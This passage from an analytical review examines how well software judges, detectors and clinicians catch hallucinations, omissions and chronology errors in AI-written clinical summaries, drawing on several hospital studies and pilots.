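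A panel of models that discussed each summary did slightly worse, at 0.768. In one case, o3-mini on its own flagged a timing error and gave the summary 3 out of 5 for organization, the same as the physicians' median. In the panel, two copies of the same model both described the chronology as clear and agreed on a score of 5.

### Training a detector with MedHal

A hospital could also train a small model to detect errors, which would be cheaper to run. Mehenni and Zouaq (2025) assembled about 349,000 true and false medical statements for this purpose in *MedHal*. They made false ones by pairing exam questions with wrong answers, swapping details between patients and having Llama 3 70B alter a sentence in a summary. Some statements came from an existing dataset. One example from it gives a creatinine of 1.7 in a patient whose usual value was 0.5, then falsely states that creatinine was normal.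 This is almost the same error as the one in the invented summary.

A version of Llama with only a billion parameters reached an F1 of 0.76 after training on these data, compared with 0.62 for the best model without that training. On details from clinical notes, however, it was only slightly better than chance. About half of the statements came from summaries of research articles, and no clinicians systematically reviewed the labels. The same large model wrote many of the false statements for both training and testing, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise that model's style.

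### Accuracy by type of error

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement between LLM judges and experts in many settings, but agreement varied widely between tasks. Overall agreement can be high even when a judge nearly always misses one type of error.

The clearest weakness of these checkers is in detecting missing information. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) planted errors in radiology reports and compared the number planted with the number that LLM judges found. The correlation was 0.87 to 0.91 for false findings but 0.74 to 0.75 for missing findings, and the judges undercounted when a report lacked more than one. Adams and colleagues had seen the same pattern with older metrics, which were best at detecting summary content that wasn't in the notes and worst at detecting details missing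 from the summary.

The best figures on timing errors come from *CliniCIRCA* (Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2026), in which Gemini 3.1 Pro checked 52 chronological summaries of hospital stays for distorted events and wrong dates. It flagged 262 errors, of which human reviewers upheld 39. That is about five flags per summary, four of them false. If a clinician needed two and a half minutes for each flag, as in the VeriFact study, reviewing a summary's flags would take longer than rating the whole summary by hand. Gemini was more useful for deciding which summaries contained any error, where its kappa with the reviewers was 0.77.

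Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, measured how well LLM judges detect misreported values. The judges assessed AI agents that look up results and place orders, so the study is only indirect evidence about summaries. Ghafouri planted 416 single errors in correct runs and had six open models judge both versions. The detection score is the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of their correct counterparts flagged, so a judge that flags everything scores zero. When told to check each step, the judges scored as follows:

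| What the judge saw | Detection when the error left the final answer unchanged | Detection when it changed the answer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the data from the record | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Access to the record made the greatest difference. Misreported clinical values remained the hardest errors to detect. Showing the judge the agent's reasoning lowered detection of them by a further 0.18, apparently because a plausible explanation made a wrong number more convincing.

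Together, the judges and a rule-based checker with access to the full record caught 97% of the planted errors. They would probably catch a smaller share of other errors, because the rules covered patient identity, doses, required tests and reported values, which were much the same things that Ghafouri had altered. Still, the result supports using ordinary programs to check numbers and dates, and the judges to interpret the text.

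### When the writer and the judge make the same mistake

A model that judges claims may share the weaknesses of the model that wrote the summary. In the early VeriFact experiments, the same model, Llama, wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims. If it misread an abbreviation while writing, it could easily misread it again while judging and label the resulting claim Supported.

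Croxford and colleagues tested whether models acting as judges favoured their own text and found no sign of it. GPT-4o often gave its own summaries lower scores than another model did. But even a strict judge can misinterpret the same sentence as the model that wrote the summary.

One response is to use a jury of different models. If three judges each miss 20% of errors, a majority vote misses about 10% when their misses are independent, but still 20% when they all miss the same errors. In the MedFactEval study, the ten-model jury agreed with the physicians much better than any single model did, so the models did not all make the same mistakes. A cheaper jury of three models from different companies also met the researchers' standard for the GPT-4o summaries.

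Planting errors is a direct way to test for shared blind spots, provided the test also includes correct versions. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) used pairs of notes that differed by one sentence and gave credit only when a model judged both correctly. However, planted errors may be more obvious than those a model makes naturally, so a judge that catches the planted ones may still miss the natural ones.

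Hospitals can look for natural errors by having clinicians check a random sample of claims. The sample has to include claims that the software labelled Supported, since checking only the flagged ones reveals false alarms but not misses. It also has to be large, because even if clinicians checked 300 Supported claims and found no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, about one in four summaries with 30 such claims would contain an undetected error, if the errors were spread at random.

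## Experiments on whether clinicians notice the errors

Software can flag a suspicious sentence, but someone still has to decide whether it is wrong. Most hospitals rely on a clinician to review every draft, flagged or not. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, researchers first described this bias in aviation and later among doctors using software that advises them. Fluent text could strengthen the bias, but the review found no study that tested this directly.

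### What a reader can see without the record

In some experiments, participants can check the patient's record, while in others they have only their own medical knowledge. This matters because only some errors can be detected from the summary alone, as the invented kidney patient shows.

| Error in the summary | With the summary alone | With the record open |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine of 1.6 called "normal" | Visible to a reader who knows the usual range | The reference range confirms the error |
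| Ibuprofen placed after the rise | Invisible, because the sequence is medically possible | The medication order gives 4 March |
| "Chronic kidney disease" | Doubtful, because the results cover six days, but older results could exist | The reader has to search the whole record and find no support |
| Creatinine of 1.6 left out | Invisible | The reader has to find the result and notice that the summary lacks it |

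Catching the misplaced ibuprofen takes almost no medical knowledge. The doctor only has to open the record and compare two dates, but a busy doctor may see no reason to. An experiment in which participants can't look anything up therefore provides little evidence of how often doctors would catch this error.

### Reviewing drafts against the record

The experiment closest to normal use took place in a paediatric emergency department. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that researchers randomised 153 children to receive a discharge document either assembled by staff from standard templates or drafted by an open model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts. Clinicians edited the drafts before signing them, and the researchers checked which of the model's errors remained.

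| Error in the draft | Number | Corrected before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) |

The numbers are small, but the gap is probably not due to chance. If the errors were independent, the true rates would be roughly 61–93% for additions and 13–48% for abbreviations.

A plausible explanation is that an added statement stands out to a doctor who has just seen the child, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation replaces something the doctor did write and reads naturally. For example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. A model that picks the wrong one adds an unsupported diagnosis, and the reader may not remember that the note contained only the abbreviation.

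None of the 117 final records for physicians had a discrepancy that reviewers rated as seriously consequential. Only 58 of those records were AI-assisted, so the true rate of such discrepancies in AI-assisted records could still be as high as about 5%. Families in the two groups understood the discharge information about equally well.

Errors in the order of events remained after review in a pilot at NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) used 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. Each admission had a summary of the hospital stay that physicians wrote at the time and a new one from an Epic tool that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

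Ten resident physicians edited both versions without knowing who or what had written them. They had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve each text. Eight senior physicians then compared the edited versions, with two of them judging each pair.

The senior physicians rated the edited AI versions as more complete than the physicians' versions, but as having more invented or wrong content. On invented or wrong content, they preferred the physician's version in 52 of the 200 comparisons (26%) and the AI version in 9.5%. The rest were ties. Most of the differences were slight. In group discussions, they attributed many of the AI errors to awkward language and events in the wrong order.

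Small and colleagues attribute the errors in chronology to repeated summarising. Because the models could accept only limited text, the tool summarised each note, combined the results into daily summaries, and then summarised the differences between days to produce the final draft. Dates could go wrong at every stage. Models that accept more text don't need this workaround.

Nobody rated the drafts before the residents edited them, so the pilot can't show what share of the errors the residents caught. Unlike the physicians who wrote the original accounts, the residents had never treated these patients. They had only the record to go by, and ten minutes is little time to check an account of a stay of nearly six days.

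Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, measured how many omissions clinicians find. Three clinicians, all co-authors, each reviewed 25 summaries of consultation transcripts and MIMIC hospital records, with the source text open. They highlighted important sentences that the summary had left out, then edited the summary. They worked unaided in 38 of the 75 reviews and saw software flags in the other 37.

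Unaided, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions and removed or rewrote 47% of the hallucinated sentences. Individual clinicians found 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions, so the result for a given patient would depend heavily on who reviewed the summary.

The 50.4% figure may overstate how well the clinicians noticed omissions. They highlighted about 33 sentences per review, more than a third of a typical source in these collections, and highlighting that many at random would have found more than a third of the omissions. GPT-5 also determined which omissions counted, and its judgments agreed with only 15% of the clinicians' highlights. The clinicians and the model used different criteria for what a summary should include, so some of the "missed" omissions may be facts that the clinicians thought unimportant.

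None of these studies planted a known number of chronology errors, misread laboratory values and unsupported diagnoses in summaries and counted how many of each the clinicians caught. That experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could make three versions of a summary, each with one of these errors, and give different clinicians different versions along with the record. They could also include correct summaries to count false alarms.

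### Tests of knowledge and advice

The lowest detection rate comes from a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that junior clinicians in the study looked for hallucinations in medical information that GPT-4o had generated for simulated encounters. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

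If a second junior clinician with the same detection rate checked the text independently, the pair would find only about 29% of the errors. But the experiment appears to have mainly tested whether clinicians recognise false medical information, so the rate does not directly apply to a doctor who can compare a summary with the patient's notes. Ashoo also warns against applying the rate to experienced physicians.

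*Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) more clearly tests knowledge. In group sessions designed to stop them looking things up, 137 general practice trainees in China judged GPT-4o's answers to exam questions. Half of the answers were right, and half were wrong or had a faulty explanation. The typical trainee accepted 86% of the good answers and 74% of the bad ones. Overall accuracy was 55%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

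The study also gives a measure called d′ (d-prime), which separates the ability to tell good answers from bad ones from a general readiness to accept answers. If H is the share of good answers accepted and F the share of bad ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A trainee who accepted good and bad answers equally often would have a d′ of 0, and one who judged 84% of each kind correctly would have a d′ of about 2. The typical rates of 86% and 74% give 1.08 − 0.64 = 0.44, close to the reported average of 0.39. The trainees accepted most answers and could hardly tell which ones were wrong.

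The trainees did worst on clinical cases, where GPT-4o also made the most mistakes. The researchers excluded five questionnaires "with all correct answers". It is unclear whether those trainees had perfect scores or had marked every answer as correct. Excluding them would bias the result in opposite directions in the two cases.

Other experiments test whether bad advice changes a doctor's own decision. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, later published in *NEJM AI*, describes a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

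| Average result over all six cases | Sound advice | Errors in three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice, so they understate the effect of a bad recommendation. If the physicians in the second group were right 90.5% of the time on those three, they were right only about 62% of the time on the three with errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, so the effect on those who read a wrong one was probably larger.

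In the trial, physicians still showed automation bias after 20 hours of training. Ashoo writes that the training made no difference to this bias, but the trial can't show that because both groups had the training.

Experience helps clinicians notice AI errors, but even very experienced clinicians miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

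*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The benefit of correct explanations may therefore not make up for the harm from misleading ones.

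These experiments are weak evidence about how many errors a reviewer would find in a summary. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may not know the right answer, but a reviewer can look up the right date for the ibuprofen in the record. The experiments are better evidence about what happens after a faulty summary passes review, because the next doctor may treat a stated diagnosis much like advice.

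### Why edit counts do not measure safety

Hospitals can't easily count the errors that reviewers miss, but software can count the words they change. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that such counts are already a common measure for AI drafts of replies to patients' messages. These counts don't establish whether a reviewer checked a draft carefully or whether the draft was accurate.

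One common formula divides the number of words added, deleted or replaced by the number of words in the final text. Four ways of editing the invented summary would score as follows.

| Edit | Words changed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3 |
| "The patient" replaced with "Mr Smith" twice | 11% | 3 |
| "Then" deleted and "on 4 March" added after "ibuprofen" | 10% | 2 |
| Last sentence deleted | 19% | 2 |

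Inserting the patient's name scores slightly higher than the correction that restores ibuprofen as a possible cause. A score of 0% is also ambiguous, because a draft that needed no changes would get the same score.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to notes from an AI scribe that 31 physicians tried at UC Davis Health in July and August 2024. In the 960 notes with data, the median share of words changed was 9.0%, and individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Physicians left 14.9% of the notes untouched.

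The physicians also rated 356 drafts from their own consultations. They reported omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%, and 5.3% of the drafts had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. They caught a wrong timeline for exposure to COVID-19 and a false statement that a patient had diabetes, so doctors can notice such errors soon after a visit, while they still remember it. But without an independent check, these ratings don't show how many errors the physicians missed.

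The ear, nose and throat specialists reported no errors in the 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed the most text, a median of 34.4% of words. Family doctors reported errors but changed 8.3%. The most likely explanation is that the specialists were rewriting the notes in their own style, but only three of them took part, and the edit data and the ratings cover different sets of notes.

The NYU residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text, although the edited AI versions had more errors. Part of the gap arose because the study divided the number of changed characters by the length of the longer version, and the AI drafts were about 25% longer before editing. The difference in the number of characters changed was not statistically significant. The residents were also supposed to make the texts complete, concise and coherent, so cutting a wordy phrase counted as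 much as correcting a false one.

Editing can make a draft worse. In the Korean emergency department study, physicians' edits lowered the average completeness score from 4.34 to 4.23 out of 5, according to JUCM.

A more useful method is to find the errors in the unedited draft and count how many remain after the clinician signs, as the researchers in the paediatric trial did. Clinicians there edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%), but 20 of the 44 errors in the table above remained afterwards, 16 of them wrong abbreviations. Yesil recommends that hospitals routinely compare unedited drafts with final records.

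### Links from the summary to its source

Linking each claim in a summary to its source should help if reviewers miss errors because opening the record takes too long. The best experimental evidence comes from lay readers. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) showed participants a medical note beside a GPT-4 summary of it. Pointing to a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note.

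The analysis covered 20 people, most of them from a council of patients and relatives. Each answered four questions about summaries containing genuine GPT-4 hallucinations, two with the links and two without. Each question had five options, and participants had to choose all the correct ones and no others, so a random guess would succeed about 3% of the time.

| Summaries with hallucinations | Without links | With links |
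|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 12.5% | 70% |
| Average time per question | 2.9 minutes | 1.8 minutes |

This is a very large effect, and the readers were also faster. Their confidence did not differ significantly, so people who were nearly always wrong felt about as sure as people who were mostly right. A hospital therefore can't use its clinicians' stated confidence to judge how well they check summaries.

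Clinicians would probably gain less from links, because they know the vocabulary and would answer more questions correctly without them. The notes were only about 300 words long, and the questions drew readers' attention to the faulty passages. In a real record, links would save much more searching, but doctors would have to decide for themselves which of 40 sentences to check.

Some errors are easier to find with links than others. The phrase "chronic kidney disease" would have no link, or one to a passage that does not support it, and either should make a reader suspicious. The misplaced ibuprofen is harder to find because its links would lead to a real medication order and a real creatinine result, and the reader would have to open both and compare the dates. Ashoo notes that there is little direct evidence on whether physicians can spot a wrong conclusion when every citation behind it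 is accurate.

Links from the summary to the note can't reveal an omitted result, because no phrase in the summary refers to it. The program by Kambhamettu and colleagues partly solves this by letting the reader hold down a key to highlight every passage in the note that the summary covers. Anything without a highlight is missing from the summary. This works on one page, but most of a long record would have no highlight, because a summary should leave most of it out.

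The links can also be wrong. Specialists checked 159 of them and found 129 fully correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 incorrect. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make a false claim look well supported.

After its pilot, NYU Langone added links from every fact in a generated summary to the original note. William Small, who led the study, says in *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review) that clinicians also need to know a model "can convince clinicians that what it is putting in front of you is correct". The hospital planned a randomised trial of the tool's effect on note quality and charting time. These outcomes would not show how many errors clinicians miss unless the trial also compared drafts with final notes.

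### Flags on doubtful sentences

Readers given links must still decide what to check. Bedi and colleagues tested software that flags summary sentences that may be unsupported and source sentences that the summary may have wrongly left out. A small model, GPT-5 mini, scores each summary sentence five times for how well the source supports it, and the software flags every sentence whose average score is at or below a threshold.

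The threshold comes from a set of n documents in which GPT-5 has already labelled the hallucinations. If R is the share of these documents with at least one hallucination that the program fails to flag, the program uses the lowest threshold for which:

(nR + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

α is the risk the hospital will accept. With 350 documents and an α of 15%, the program may miss a hallucination in at most 51 documents. For new documents of the same kind, the chance of an unflagged hallucination should also be at most 15%. The guarantee depends on GPT-5's labels and on the new documents being similar to the original ones. When the researchers set the threshold on short discharge records and applied it to long ones, the rate rose to 17.5%.

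Reviewers have to check much more text to find omissions than to find hallucinations. Across five kinds of document, the program flagged 8–24% of summary sentences as possible hallucinations and caught 83–95% of the sentences that GPT-5 had labelled as hallucinations. To find omissions from summaries of long discharge records, it marked an average of 236 source sentences, about two thirds of the record, so a doctor might as well read the whole record.

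In the test with three clinicians, which used an earlier version of the program, the clinicians highlighted 50.4% of omissions without flags and 60.3% with them, an increase that could be due to chance. Including omissions that only the software had marked, the share found with flags was 79.0%. Reviews with flags took no longer. Only about one flag in six pointed to an omission that GPT-5 classified as genuine, which gives busy readers a good reason to start ignoring the flags.

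The clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of the hallucinated sentences with flags, compared with 47% without. The flags probably don't explain the difference, because the clinicians edited 51% of flagged sentences and 58% of unflagged ones. One clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch and so relied less on the flags. Editing lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points, with or without flags, according to a GPT-5 check of 70 edited summaries.

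## Summary tools measured in hospital use

In the experiments, researchers chose the summaries and examined every edit. A hospital that uses a summary tool every day has to estimate the tool's error rate differently, either by using software to check the claims in the summaries or by asking the clinicians who read them. The two methods have given very different results.

### Epic's tool in seven hospitals

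In a preprint posted in August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated IP Insights, an Epic summary tool, in a seven-hospital health system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main results but omits the model behind the tool and the dates of the summaries. The tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters and used an average of 5.8% of the available notes.

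Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking. Which notes the tool left out matters more than the share, because about half of the words in clinical notes repeat earlier text, and a summary of one hospital stay may not need notes from ten years ago.

The researchers built a hallucination detector that splits each summary into single-fact claims. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared its results with physicians' judgements on five others, and applied it to the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims, or about seven of the 60 claims in an average summary.

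Yesil Science describes these claims as "fabricated" but does not define hallucination. A flagged claim could be an invention, a contradiction, a reasonable inference or a true statement from a part of the record that the detector did not search. Vachhani and colleagues found that the definition alone could change the rate nearly fourfold in their consultation notes. The article also does not report errors in dates, laboratory values and diagnoses separately, so the seven flagged claims could be mostly trivial or include a false diagnosis of chronic kidney disease.

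### How reliable the 11.79% is

The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of the 295 claims in the five test summaries, which means they disagreed on nine. If *f* is the share of all claims that the detector wrongly flagged and *m* the share of hallucinations that it missed:

true rate = flagged rate − *f* + *m*

The overall agreement puts the sum of *f* and *m* at about 3% but does not determine the size of each. If the same level of disagreement held for all 671 summaries, the true rate would depend on the direction of the disagreement.

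| Disagreements | True rate | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| All false alarms | 8.7% | About a quarter of the flags are wrong |
| Evenly split | 11.8% | About one flag in eight is wrong, and the detector misses as many hallucinations |
| All missed hallucinations | 14.8% | The detector misses about a fifth of hallucinations |

Even this range is too narrow, because nine disagreements are too few to measure the detector's error rate precisely. If the 295 claims were independent, the disagreement rate could be as high as about 5.7%, which would put the true hallucination rate anywhere from 6% to 17.5%. Claims from the same summary are not really independent, so the uncertainty is larger still.

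As with VeriFact, agreement is high partly because most claims are correct. If about 12% of the test claims were hallucinations, even a detector that flagged nothing would have reached about 88% agreement. If the physicians saw the detector's labels before deciding, that would have raised agreement further.

The tool still looks inaccurate, because even at the bottom of the wider range, an average summary would contain between three and four unsupported claims by the physicians' standard. The rate does not measure how many of those claims could affect a patient's care.

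### The same patient summarised twice

Bodanki and colleagues also compared 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries. According to Yesil Science, 32.7% of the pairs were identical word for word and 37.9% had the same meaning.

These percentages correspond to 126 and 146 pairs. If identical texts also counted as having the same meaning, only 20 of the 259 pairs with different wording had the same meaning, so when the tool changed the wording, it nearly always changed the content too.

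Two versions of a summary can differ and both be accurate. For example, one might mention the patient's ibuprofen and the other her old knee operation. A clinician may also have added a note between the two versions, in which case the summary should change. Yesil Science does not say whether the record stayed the same.

If a tool summarized the same record differently each time, two doctors who opened the same chart could read different accounts of the patient, and a clinician who had checked one version would know little about the accuracy of the next. Hospitals can easily test for this by generating two summaries from an unchanged record. The test needs no answer key, but it can't detect an error that appears in both versions.

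### The errors Stanford found in ChatEHR

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about the kinds of error in a live tool. The tool, Stanford's ChatEHR, lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's whole record. Stanford opened it to about 7,000 clinicians in September 2025, after a pilot with 150 users. Summaries were the most common request.

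The team checked 719 summaries from a 10% sample of sessions between September and December 2025. They used a modified version of VeriFact, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The average summary had 2.33 unsupported claims, of which 1.60 contradicted the record and 0.73 had no basis in it.

In an earlier check of 447 summaries from the July pilot, the average was 2.49. Shah and colleagues reviewed errors from that check by hand and found mainly four kinds: the wrong sequence of events, confused numbers such as laboratory values or vital signs, actions attributed to the wrong person, and misread care plans. For example, a summary might present tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem. They give no count for each kind, but the misplaced ibuprofen and the misread creatinine are errors of the first two kinds. Unsupported diagnoses could also count as contradictions, because the judge's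 instructions include the case of a summary presenting a "probable" diagnosis as definite.

Unsupported claims were concentrated in some of the 719 summaries. Half of the summaries had at most one, whereas only about a third would have if the claims had been spread at random. The other half must have averaged at least 3.7 unsupported claims each. A hospital could therefore gain a lot by finding out which patients or requests produce the worst summaries.

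Shah and colleagues do not report how often clinicians agreed with their checker. The agreement figures for the original VeriFact do not apply to it, because it uses a different judge and checks 500-character passages instead of atomic claims. The checker also counts a fact as unsupported if a reader could infer it only with outside medical knowledge, so a summary that correctly inferred acute kidney injury from the invented patient's creatinine results could fail.

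The sequence errors may come from the length of the records, some of which reach 20 million tokens. When a record exceeds the model's limit, ChatEHR splits it, processes the parts in parallel and combines the results. Small and colleagues blamed a similar workaround for the chronology errors in the NYU pilot. Shah and colleagues do not make this link, but they list the handling of time as an unsolved problem.

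Results also varied between tasks. In 2024 pilots, reviewers judged as usable two thirds of the summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic, but only an eighth of the draft shift summaries for nurses. The shift summaries relied heavily on charted measurements and medications, while the clinic summaries came from notes. The clinic pilot covered only 29 patients, so the gap may not be typical.

### Drafts rated by the physicians who used them

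A second Stanford tool, MedAgentBrief, drafts the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. Stanford University (2026) reports a pilot in a Stanford unit at Sequoia Hospital, a community hospital with less seriously ill patients than the main site. From August to October 2025, the tool sent 11 physicians new drafts every night.

The tool used Gemini 2.5 Pro. It first wrote a draft from the admission note and the latest progress note, then revised it using the other notes in chronological order, as TechTarget describes. It also added citations.

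The pilot covered 384 discharges, and physicians used the AI text in 219 of them (57%). They gave feedback on 100 drafts.

| Physicians' feedback | Drafts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Omission | 25 |
| Factual mistake | 20 |
| Invented content | 2 |
| No potential for harm if left unedited | 88 |
| Mild harm possible | 11 |
| Moderate harm likely | 1 |

The physician thought harm was unlikely in nine of the 11 drafts that could cause mild harm. Nobody reported a draft that could cause severe harm. Stanford University calls the errors rare. That is fair for invented content, but not for omissions, which appeared in a quarter of the drafts, or factual mistakes, which appeared in a fifth.

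The pilot's main weakness is that physicians chose which drafts to rate. They rated 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of those they did not use. Some probably ignored a draft because it was bad and then saw no reason to fill in a form about it. Others may have written their own text first. If the unused drafts were worse, the pilot underestimates the error rates.

The physicians also reported only the errors they noticed. They knew their patients, which should have helped them spot a false diagnosis, but the feedback form did not require them to check every statement against the record. Even if they caught every error in the 100 drafts, finding invented content in two of them is consistent with a true rate of invented content of up to about 7%.

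According to epocrates, many of the omissions concerned events after the overnight draft, laboratory and pathology data stored outside the notes, or details that the model did not treat as important. A hospital could fix the first two problems by updating the draft at discharge and giving the model the laboratory tables. The third is harder to fix because it requires deciding what the next doctor needs.

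Two thirds of the physicians felt that the tool saved time, epocrates reports, but the measured saving was not statistically significant. Five of the seven physicians with earlier data for comparison were up to 2.9 minutes faster per summary, and the other two were up to 1.5 minutes slower.

### Why 12% and 2% are not comparable

The 12% figure for Epic's tool and the 2% figure for MedAgentBrief are not comparable rates of invented facts, because the two studies counted different things and found the errors in different ways.

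| | Epic IP Insights | MedAgentBrief | ChatEHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looked for errors | Software | Physicians using the drafts | Software |
| Summaries checked | 671 | 100 that physicians chose to rate | 719 from a sample of sessions |
| Unit | Share of claims | Share of summaries | Claims per summary |
| Result | 11.79% | 2% with invented content, 20% with factual mistakes | 2.33 |

The gap is larger when both figures are expressed per summary. If the flagged claims were spread at random, about 99.9% of Epic summaries with 60 claims would contain at least one, whereas one in 50 MedAgentBrief drafts had invented content. If the Epic detector also flagged contradictions, it would be fairer to count the MedAgentBrief drafts that had invented content or a factual mistake. These were at most 22 out of 100, so the gap would still be large.

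Some of this may reflect a real difference in quality, since MedAgentBrief read the notes from a single stay and its developers had added steps to cross-check the draft. But a program that examines 60 claims one by one will flag far more than a physician who reads the draft once and reports what seems wrong, because the program also flags trivial faults and some true statements and the physician misses errors that read well.

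Stanford checked ChatEHR's summaries with software and also collected user ratings, and the results suggest that the choice of method matters. The software flagged at least two unsupported claims in half of the summaries, yet 72.6% of the ratings for summaries of patients' histories were positive. Users may have judged the errors unimportant or not noticed them.

A fair comparison of the tools requires running them on the same patients' records and checking both sets of summaries by the same method. Grolleau and colleagues, who introduced MedAgentBrief, proposed using their jury of language models to monitor safety continuously, but the pilot's error figures came from physicians.

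### Fewer reports as use grew

A Belgian hospital found that clinicians report less when a tool becomes routine. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels. The assistant answered questions and summarised documents using Qwen3-235B, an open model that ran on the hospital's own server. Users could rate each answer and give a reason.

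| | Pilot | Routine use, May to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 28 physicians | 1,028 physicians, nurses and students |
| Conversations | 482 | 14,910 |
| Ratings | 47 | 190 |
| Share of answers rated | 5.8% | Under 1% |
| Negative ratings | 22 | 100 |

Negative ratings fell from 2.7% of answers in the pilot to about 0.5% in routine use, most likely because users gave less feedback rather than because the answers got better. The negative share of all ratings rose slightly, from 47% to 53%. Counting complaints would therefore have been an unreliable way for the hospital to monitor safety.

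Griot and colleagues suggest that clinicians gave little feedback during the pilot because they were busy, were not required to respond, had to click again to add each detail, and had no reason to comment when an answer was good enough. They also think the pilot's volunteers were unusually engaged and may have given more feedback because they knew they were in a study.

The comments from the pilot show why ratings are hard to count even when people give them. The only reported hallucination was a statement that doctors were considering palliative care, which did not appear in the notes, but the physician added that it was true. Another user complained that the assistant confused preventive and therapeutic doses of blood thinners and put the timeline in the wrong order. That comment was labeled "misunderstanding", so a count of the labels would not reveal a chronology error. One user reported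 that the assistant had transcribed the details of an eye operation incorrectly, yet rated the answer positively.

Other hospitals have received similarly little feedback. About 5% of ChatEHR users rated answers, and physicians rated 4.7% of the notes in Taylor and colleagues' scribe pilot. MedAgentBrief received feedback for about a quarter of discharges, but it had only 11 users, who received a form with every draft.

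Griot and colleagues propose that hospitals regularly check samples of conversations and use a second model to look for unsafe answers. Random samples can be used to estimate the error rate because they include answers that nobody complained about. The 190 voluntary ratings took less work but can't be used this way. If clinicians had instead checked 190 random answers and found errors in 10%, the hospital would have known the rate to within about four percentage points.

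Shah and colleagues suggest also tracking how often users open the source documents, because they worry that clinicians will check less as they get used to the tool. Complaints could then fall because fewer people are looking for errors, and a record of opened sources would help distinguish this from a real improvement.

Reporting systems that cover many hospitals have the same limits. ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Such a network can reveal a rare but dangerous fault that no single hospital would recognise as a pattern, but only if someone notices the errors and realises that they came from an AI tool. A doctor who avoids a drug because a summary put two events in the wrong order may never have reason to report anything. Calculating an error rate also requires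 knowing how many summaries the hospitals generated.

### What surveys can measure

Surveys reach clinicians who never file a report, but they rely on the clinicians' memory. Kim and colleagues, who had physicians mark the answers about published cases, also surveyed 70 clinicians, and 91.8% said they had encountered medical hallucinations. No whole number out of 70 gives 91.8%, so some clinicians probably did not answer the question. Either 45 of 49 answers or 56 of 61 would give that percentage.

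The result shows that clinicians commonly meet hallucinations and recognise at least some of them. It is weak evidence of how often a model hallucinates, because the chance of having seen a hallucination depends on how much a person has used the models. If one answer in ten contains a hallucination that the user notices, about 92% of users will have seen one after 24 answers. If one in 100 does, it takes about 250 answers to reach the same share. The survey result could therefore arise if clinicians had tried a poor model a few times or if they used a much better one every day. The survey also covers medical hallucinations in general, which may have occurred in answers to medical questions and not in summaries of records.

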